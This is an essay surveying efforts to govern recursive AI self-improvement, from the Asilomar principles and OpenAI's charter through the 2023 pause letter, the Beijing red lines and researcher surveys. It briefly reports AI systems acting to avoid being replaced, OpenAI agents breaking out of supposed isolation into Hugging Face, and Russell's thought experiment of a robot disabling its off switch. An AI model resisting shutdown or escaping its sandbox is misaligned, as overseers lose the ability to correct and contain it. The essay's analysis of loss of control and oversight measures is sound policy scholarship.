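It looks like a rule, but it is hard to see what it would have stopped anyone from doing:

- It covers only systems *designed* to improve themselves. A company that builds a general programming assistant and then uses it to write the next model could say that the principle doesn't apply.
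- Nobody has to decide whether a system "could lead" to rapid growth. In practice the developer would judge its own project.
- "Strict" measures could mean almost anything. The NIH guidelines of 1976 had spelled out the precautions for every permitted experiment.
- It has no penalty, no inspector and no duty to tell anyone that such work has begun.

It also assumes that people are allowed to build these systems. A company could have signed in 2017 and begun automating its own research the next day without violating it.

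Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting, noticed part of the problem within weeks. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard (2017) objected that the two principles on transparency covered only harm AI had already caused and its role in court decisions. He thought this was much too narrow, because many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. Without wider disclosure, outsiders could not have known whether anyone was obeying principle 22.

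Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, criticised the whole exercise as vague, voluntary self-regulation by invited guests, which let industry set the terms of public debate. They overreach when they claim that much of the meeting dealt with ways to circumvent regulation, since one of the session descriptions they quote is about updating laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. But they draw a useful comparison with biology. In 2000, many of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference met there again with ethicists, lawyers and historians to ask whether their model still worked. They concluded that it didn't, partly because commercial interests in genetics had created conflicts of interest that undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Commercial interests were already present at the 2017 AI meeting, where some of the guests ran AI companies.

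The principles eventually received 5,720 signatures. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, reproduces all 23 principles, including number 22, but a resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and creates no duties.

The vote shows that the subject had become respectable. Many senior AI researchers endorsed a sentence about recursive self-improvement, which would have been hard to imagine in 2009. But they didn't necessarily expect it to happen. The institute had chosen its guests, and someone who thought self-improving machines were impossible could still agree that they should be controlled.

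### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Musk, Sutskever, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Its charter, published in April 2018, went much further than Asilomar's Principle 5, under which developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. OpenAI wrote that it feared a race in the last stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

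Unlike principle 22, this commitment specifies who would act, what they would do and roughly when. If OpenAI had ever carried it out, the company would have given up more than the biologists did in 1974, because it would have let a rival take the main prize.

The conditions on this promise were loose. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it had an incentive to find fault. If the leader seemed reckless, the promise did not apply and OpenAI could keep competing. The promise also did not cover two careful companies that were equally close to success. OpenAI would need to know how close a rival was, but the same charter said that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, and a rival with the same concerns would also publish less. Recursive self-improvement makes this problem worse, because a laboratory whose systems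 had begun to speed up its research might go from unlikely to almost certain to succeed before anyone outside noticed.

The charter also said that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, since advocacy alone would not be enough. A laboratory that believes this has a reason to compete hard until it must stop.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise to stop competing, presenting it alongside a cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it later restructured as a for-profit company. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles, and Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*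 (2026) pointed out that the promise was not among them. The 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so it was unclear whether the promise still held. OpenAI appears never to have invoked it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a neural network trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given two sentences about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fluent news story that quoted an invented biologist. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions, though not very well, and nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Less than three years earlier, the Stanford panel had written that every application needed its own careful construction.

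The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk, so it withheld the model and published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size. It called the decision an experiment and cited its charter's prediction that it would publish less. It released larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them, and released the full model on 5 November.

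Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing other scientists from reproducing its results. LeCun joked that every new human can also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Others complained that OpenAI had given the press a frightening story about a model that academics could not examine. This complaint was reasonable, since OpenAI was asking people to trust an assessment of the danger that they could not check.

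Withholding the model also didn't stop others from replicating it for long. In August 2019 two young researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, which they said had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. But OpenAI's example did have some influence. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release a copy too, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, because he didn't want to set a precedent for ignoring safety concerns.

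When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or the nine-month delay may have given people time to prepare, and nobody could tell from the experiment which was true. The biologists faced a similar uncertainty when they relaxed their rules in 1979, but by then they had spent several years testing whether their bacteria could survive and spread.

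OpenAI had delayed publishing GPT-2 but had not paused any research. It went on to train GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and in June 2020 began offering access to it through a commercial service while keeping the model itself private. OpenAI said this was safer, because it could cut off customers who misused the model, and that the revenue would help pay for its research.

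## Pause letters and proposed red lines, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. By the end of the month, more than a thousand people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything stronger. In 2015 the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn had compared advanced AI to a rocket without suggesting that anybody slow down. Scientists and campaign groups issued a series of other appeals after the letter. The early ones were about large models or danger in general, but by 2026 new appeals named recursive self-improvement and asked governments to forbid some forms of it.

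### Six months without anything stronger than GPT-4

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key companies. If the companies didn't agree quickly, the letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

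The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bart Selman. The Future of Life Institute listed Selman as a past president of AAAI, and he had also co-chaired AAAI's sceptical 2009 panel.

The 2023 letter was closer to the biologists' letter of 1974 than any earlier appeal in AI, because it specified which work to pause, for how long and why. But the biologists had put off their own experiments, and few of the people who signed in 2023 were training large models. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

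The limit was also hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is not the same as more powerful. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so its rivals could not have known whether their models were larger.

Nobody paused. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI, Microsoft and Google made no comment on the first day. In April Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he didn't offer this as a concession, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. In May Google announced it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4.

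Also in April, 19 people who had led AAAI or were about to lead it published a letter offering "a balanced perspective". They listed errors, bias, privacy, malicious use and jobs as concerns, but not loss of control. They wanted governments to fund university research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications", and they wanted companies to give academics access to their systems. They did not ask anyone to stop. Both chairs of the 2009 panel signed, so within a few weeks Selman had signed both a request for a moratorium and a letter without one. The two are compatible, since someone can want a short halt and a long research programme. Still, the field's main scientific society had once again produced a research agenda, and this one would have helped its own members do their work.

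### From a single sentence to a plan for governments

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including top executives from three of the leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter.

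The heads of the companies probably signed this statement because it contained no request, so they could agree with every word and change nothing. The statement affected what people could say in public without embarrassment. After the company heads had said that their product might kill everyone, the idea was harder to dismiss as science fiction.

Many people in computing disagreed. In July BCS, the British professional body for information technology, published a reply calling AI a force for good, which more than 1,300 people signed. Taylor (2023) quoted its chief executive's view that AI need not lead to "evil robot overlords" if licensed, ethical professionals built the systems. BCS registers such professionals, so it stood to gain from this remedy.

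*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), gave governments a fuller set of recommendations. The final version appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included Russell, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety, and asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

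The most useful idea from Bengio and colleagues was a rule that takes effect automatically when AI systems reach certain capabilities and relaxes if progress slows. People who disagree about when dangerous systems will arrive can still agree on such a rule today, because it would cost a company very little if its models stayed weak. The six-month pause would have cost companies money immediately, whether or not the danger was close. Bengio and colleagues also wanted to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within set limits. For systems that might escape human control, they said governments should be ready to license development and to "halt their development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities".

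The paper briefly discusses AI speeding up AI research, giving programming and chip design as examples, and warns that AI could "progress explosively". But it proposes no rule specifically for self-improvement.

At a summit in Seoul the day after publication, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The promise resembled the "if-then" commitments that Bengio and colleagues had wanted from companies until laws were ready, but each company would choose its own thresholds and no regulator would enforce the promise. No major company appears to have met the one-third target.

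### The Beijing red line

By then some of the same scientists had drafted a rule about self-improvement. In October 2023 Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Russell said at the first meeting that if developers cannot show that a system is safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

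The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton also took part. It produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five red lines. Four cover seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators. The other rules out any system that could replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement here includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which describes recursive self-improvement without using the term.

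The scientists in Beijing based this red line on what a system can do, whereas the Asilomar principle of 2017 covered only systems *designed* to improve themselves. A general-purpose assistant that turned out to be good at AI research would therefore count under the Beijing line. The scientists also listed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above set thresholds, developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, and countries could sell AI abroad only if an international audit found their domestic rules adequate.

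The phrase "approval and assistance" is hard to apply. If AI systems do most of a company's research and a manager signs off each new model, people have clearly approved the models, but it is unclear whether they have assisted. The statement doesn't specify how much a person must contribute, which matters as automation gradually advances.

On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting published in March 2024. The meeting did not lead to a treaty. In Venice that September, the group also proposed international emergency preparedness agreements between national safety authorities. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces another of the group's demands, that developers demonstrate to their own governments that they will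 not cross red lines like those from Beijing. The group met again in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in 2026, where the subject was losing control of increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

People close to the Chinese leadership have also raised the subject. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement might lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The dialogues show that some eminent Chinese researchers want limits too, although Western opponents of a pause often assume that Chinese researchers would ignore one. None of these researchers can commit the Chinese government.

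### Singapore and the United Nations

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists the research topics they agreed on. They deliberately left out policy and looked for work that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The document includes AI research and development among the abilities that might help a system undermine human control. The participants acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

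A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gave automated research its own heading. It reported that companies were using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and that their own staff might therefore struggle to understand how the supervision worked. It called for ways to measure how far companies have automated their research, and for secure channels through which outside authorities could learn about powerful systems in use inside a company. Governments would need such measurements to enforce a limit on automated research.

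On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced a call at the United Nations for governments to reach an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. The agreement was to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, including ten Nobel laureates. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer both signed. The later list of more than 300 names includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

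The call does not commit its signatories to any particular red line. Its organisers give examples separately on their website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, including a prohibition on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". They credit this example to the Beijing scientists but omit their requirement for human assistance.

Leaving the red lines unspecified made the statement easier to sign but postponed the harder work of agreeing on them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of the follow-up meetings, sorts the participants' proposals into seven areas, including loss of control, but the specific lines "do not represent full consensus". The organisers report six workshops and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries in the first six months, but do not name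 any state that has adopted a red line as a result.

In July 2026 all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the routes by which the organisers had hoped to reach an agreement. The session was one of that summer's AI meetings, the subject of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In early December, less than four weeks before the deadline, there appeared to be no agreement of the kind the organisers wanted.

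### Prohibiting superintelligence, then the road to it

The Future of Life Institute published its next appeal on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. By August 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed. The company chiefs who had warned of extinction in 2023 were not among the initial signatories.

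Supporters disagreed about what they had signed. In the institute's press release, republished as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Max Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence, whereas Russell said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell's reading holds if scientists can realistically reach the required consensus, but nobody named a body to decide when they had. The biologists' moratorium also ended with a scientific judgement, but the biologists who proposed it had called a meeting to make that judgement.

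Tegmark told reporters that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but the institute's poll does not establish this. The figure counts everyone except the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, and a person can want regulation without objecting to the race. The better figure is the 64% who thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

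A ban on superintelligence also doesn't specify when in development a company must stop. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, their developers may not know which version will be superintelligent until they have built it. Two appeals in 2026 addressed the steps leading to superintelligence.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January, and the Future of Life Institute released it on 4 March. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and adds that developers must not design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve". Most of it concerns other issues, such as children, labelling, monopolies and company liability. Teachers' unions, actors' unions and evangelical leaders endorsed it.

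In July more than 30 Nobel laureates met in and around Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war, according to Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*. Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, helped organise the event and described it in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). The participants declared in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) that no organisation should start, and no government permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. Earlier drafters had avoided the technical term "recursive self-improvement". The participants also called on governments and companies to set up the verification and testing that a coordinated slowdown would need.

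These texts differ a good deal in what they would stop.

| Text | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | A system able to improve itself, or build an equal or better one, without human approval and assistance | Heavily automated research, if people approve the results and do some of the work |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, example on its website | Developing or deploying a system that can significantly improve itself without human authorisation | Full automation, once somebody authorises it |
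| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Designing a system so that it can improve itself autonomously | A general assistant that proves able to do AI research, on a narrow reading of "designed" |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, July 2026 | Fully automated self-improvement that nobody can monitor and halt | Full automation with working monitors and an off switch |

The language became more explicit but not stricter. The Beijing scientists wanted a person to take part in making every successor. The Rome laureates would accept a fully automated process if people could monitor and stop it. The Rome rule may be more practical, since a company can test an off switch. But a company can also be wrong about its safeguards, as OpenAI was that same month when its supposedly isolated agents broke into Hugging Face.

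### LeCun's case that the danger is misjudged

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had signed the 2015 call for research. When a Twitter user wrote that he had also signed the pause letter, he replied that he hadn't and that he disagreed with its premise. In another post he imagined the Catholic Church of 1440 demanding a six-month moratorium on the printing press. He and Andrew Ng argued against the letter in an online discussion on 7 April 2023, and LeCun compared calls to slow research to a new obscurantism.

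Part of LeCun's case is that large language models will not lead to superintelligence. These models write an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of introducing an error that the answer cannot recover from, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of staying correct. LeCun concluded that longer tasks would defeat these models however large they became, and that human-level AI would need new designs with a model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He argued that working out how to make such a design safe before anyone has one is like trying to make jet airliners safe before anyone has invented the jet engine. In 2024 he wrote that researchers should first find a hint of a design for something smarter than a house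 cat.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A system that runs the program it has just written can detect a failure and try again. By 2026 such systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, which should have been impossible if errors only accumulated. LeCun may still be right that machines need something more to match people in the physical world, but a system may not need it to do AI research, just as it may not need Rodney Brooks's robot hands.

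He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Scientific American* in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because evolution shaped them as social animals, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Russell replied on Facebook with a thought experiment. A robot's only reward is for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. However small the chance of being switched off, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no urge to survive or to rule.

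LeCun answered that nobody competent would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without building in safeguards, and that engineers would correct the faults they found. Both men accept that a badly specified machine would be dangerous, but they disagree about how easily people can specify one well. Recent evidence partly supports each of them. The 2026 Singapore document cites cases in which AI systems used their limited abilities to undermine control, for instance to avoid being replaced, which their developers presumably did not want. But in its assessment, current abilities were not enough for people to lose control altogether.

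LeCun's confidence that faults in AI can be corrected depends on his expectation that human-level AI will arrive gradually, over many versions. Airliners became safe that way, after decades of accidents and repairs. Correction would work less well if automated research compressed years of versions into a few months, because there would be fewer chances to find a fault before the next system arrived. LeCun does not expect this, and if he is right about the pace, most of his case holds even though his argument about errors fails.

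### Gebru and colleagues on present harms

A footnote to the pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a critical reply within days on the website of the DAIR Institute. Gebru, who had left Google in a dispute over the paper, had founded the institute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the letter and the reply to frame the debate that followed.

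Gebru and her colleagues agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks on synthetic media, but objected to how it described the problem. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and makes them seem responsible for harm caused by the people and companies that choose to build and sell them. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, synthetic media that spread prejudice and pollute public information, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that companies race by choice, for profit, and that a regulator could require them to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Joanna Bryson had similarly warned that companies would try to escape responsibility by assigning it to robots.

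LeCun also worried about concentrated power, and in October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of stoking fear to get rules that would shut out competitors. Paul Dourish of the University of California, Irvine, saw a different weakness in a pause. He said in an article by Shani Murray that research was only half of the race and the incentives and rewards behind it were the other half. A six-month halt would leave those incentives unchanged.

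In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more. This is good evidence about the public, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or funders, who have limited money.

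Gebru and her colleagues had a stronger point about responsibility, and later drafters seem to have accepted it. The Pro-Human Declaration addresses liability and child protection alongside superintelligence. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a critic of the extinction warnings in 2023, endorsed it. But describing present harms cannot show that future ones are imaginary. Requiring companies to disclose their data would also do little to reveal whether their systems had started to build better systems.

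### Can anyone enforce a pause?

Ng objected in March 2023 that there was no realistic way to stop every team from training larger models unless governments stepped in, and that it would be terrible policy for governments to halt a technology they did not understand. In 1993, Vinge had said much the same about laws against superhuman machines.

The case has become more detailed since then. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and staff, so each will want proof that the others have stopped, but software work is hard to inspect. A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time. According to Bengio and colleagues in *Science*, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these gains cut the cost of training a model of given ability by a factor of about 3.5 a year, or more than 40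 in three years. A rule that constrains five companies at first might have to constrain hundreds later. If factories keep making chips during a pause, companies could also advance sharply as soon as it ends.

Defenders of a pause can reply that the most capable models still need huge data centres full of specialised chips that few firms make. That is why the Beijing scientists wanted governments to register large training runs. The organisers of the red lines call also cite older treaties. Their best precedent is the ban on chemical weapons, under which inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale for years.

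A six-month pause on very large training runs looks enforceable in principle if the governments of the United States and China both want it, because each run occupies a data centre for weeks or months. Neither government wanted one in 2023. A rule against self-improvement is harder to check. Automated research consists of code, small experiments and decisions about what to try next, and this work may look the same from outside whether people or machines do it. An inspector would need access to the company's records and a way to measure how much of the work its staff still do.

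The 2026 Singapore document lists measures like these as research still to be done, along with hardware that would let a company prove it had kept a promise without revealing its secrets. In July about 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support developing tools for pacing automated research, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter.

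## What surveys and interviews say researchers believe

About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 request for ways to pace automated research, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues read it and declined. The number of signatures on any open letter doesn't show whether the people who didn't sign disagreed with it, never saw it or disliked one sentence.

Survey organisers start from a defined group, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and can report what share of it answered. That makes a survey better evidence of what a profession thinks, though most people usually don't reply, and those who do may be unusually interested in the subject. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited researchers to take the 2012–13 survey behind *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, they warned that the results would not reflect the field unless nearly everyone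 answered, but only about three in ten did.

### Conference authors in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited all 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences of 2015 to take the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 352 (21%) answered. They paid participants and left the subject out of the invitation so as not to attract people with strong views.

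Several questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which the organisers defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that it would arrive within 45 years. The median respondent saw a 10% chance that, two years later, machines would be vastly better than people at everything. When the organisers described the argument for an intelligence explosion, 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct and 50% thought it unlikely. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

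These researchers were less dismissive than the AAAI panel had been in 2009, but they saw little urgency. The organisers showed some of them Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced machine might pursue the wrong objective. About 70% called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. John McCarthy had taken much the same position in 1972.

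Researchers' forecasts deserve limited trust. Respondents to one survey expected machines to be able to do every task in 45 years, yet in every large region the median respondent expected the job of AI researcher to resist full automation for at least 80 years, even though such machines could do that job too. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but researchers were still waiting for this in 2023. They expected AI to take 43 years to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, but by 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures.

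Grace and colleagues found that the non-respondents they checked had 65% more citations on average than respondents and about two and a half more years in the field, though they described the differences between the two groups as small. Seniority made no clear difference to when respondents expected high-level machine intelligence, so the imbalance may not have distorted the main forecast much.

### The larger survey of 2023

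AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey again in 2022 and then on a much larger scale in October 2023, half a year after the pause letter. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results in a journal two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They surveyed researchers who had published in any of six venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

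The forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 forecast. Opinions about what would follow had changed little. The median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely to be right as wrong, and still saw a 10% chance of vastly superior machines within two years of high-level machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts, each participant answered only one of the three questions on the subject.

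Respondents judged an argument that assumes AI systems already do nearly all research and development. It concludes that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. At that speed, five years of advances would fit into six months, which is close to Chan and Winter's definition of an intelligence explosion, except that it covers all technology. Because the argument takes automation as given, the answers don't show how soon respondents expected automated AI research. The two-year questions count from the point when machines outperform people at everything, including wiring a house. A researcher who expected an explosion to begin inside a software company years before then had no good way to say so.

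### How the wording changes the answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The organisers defended the extinction questions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, pointing out that everyone who finished the survey had answered two of them and that the four different wordings drew similar answers.

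This shows that the 5% figure did not come from one badly worded question. It doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because all four wordings mentioned extinction. For Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers described their concerns in their own words, and existential risk was not among the top ten.

The results below come from different questions, and most of the respondents in the last row were not AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of one of the 2023 questions.

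| What people estimated or described | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2,704 conference authors, 2023 | Median 5% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 of the same authors | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 of the same authors | Median 5% |
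| Chance that human inability to control AI causes such an outcome | 661 of the same authors | Median 10% |
| Their main worry about AI, in their own words | AI researchers surveyed by Responsible AI UK | 3% most worried about existential risk |
| Chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, slightly reworded | Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Median between 40% and 60% |

The fourth result is higher than the second, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another survey, in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw the odds of other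 rare events.

A 5% median is therefore weak evidence about the size of the danger, but better evidence that the typical author at these conferences did not regard it as absurd. This is compatible with the 3% figure, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than half also thought that other people's fears about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

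### Faster or slower?

The 2023 organisers also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. Respondents therefore didn't have to worry about rivals carrying on, so their answers should show what they would want if everybody could be made to comply. They split almost evenly, with 35% wanting slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Only 5% chose "much slower", but this understates support for something like the pause letter, because a six-month halt would take up a tenth of the five years and most people would probably call that "somewhat slower".

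In a later survey of AI researchers, covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. This doesn't necessarily show a shift towards caution, because the question was different, and someone content with the current speed could also object to "as quickly as possible".

The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% by 2023.

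### The AAAI survey of 2025

In 2024 Francesca Rossi of IBM, then president of AAAI, assembled 24 experienced researchers to report on the future of the field. They included both chairs of the 2009 panel, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, along with Stuart Russell and Rodney Brooks, who disagree sharply about the danger of advanced AI. AAAI published their report in March 2025 with the results of a survey of its wider community (AAAI 2025).

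The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds were academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% took the questions on robots and other embodied AI. The chapter on that topic includes a warning about the resulting bias.

According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches would not be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Van der Weij wrote in a web forum summary that 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

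About 70% of the survey's respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there was a way to fully control such systems. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that the majority either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, and describes the group in favour as smaller "yet notable".

Sixteen years after the first AAAI panel, about three in ten respondents from the same society would stop a central line of AI research. But the proposed halt would last until AI could be fully controlled, which might never happen, so somebody who would accept a temporary halt like the biologists' might reject this one. Most respondents also thought that current methods wouldn't reach AGI, so for them a halt would have guarded against something remote. The question did not cover automated AI research.

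### Twenty-five interviews about automated research

Nobody appears to have published a large survey of AI researchers with comparable questions in 2026, so the last one predates the systems that now write most of the code at AI companies. The 2025 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger are more recent and deal directly with automated research, but they cover far fewer people.

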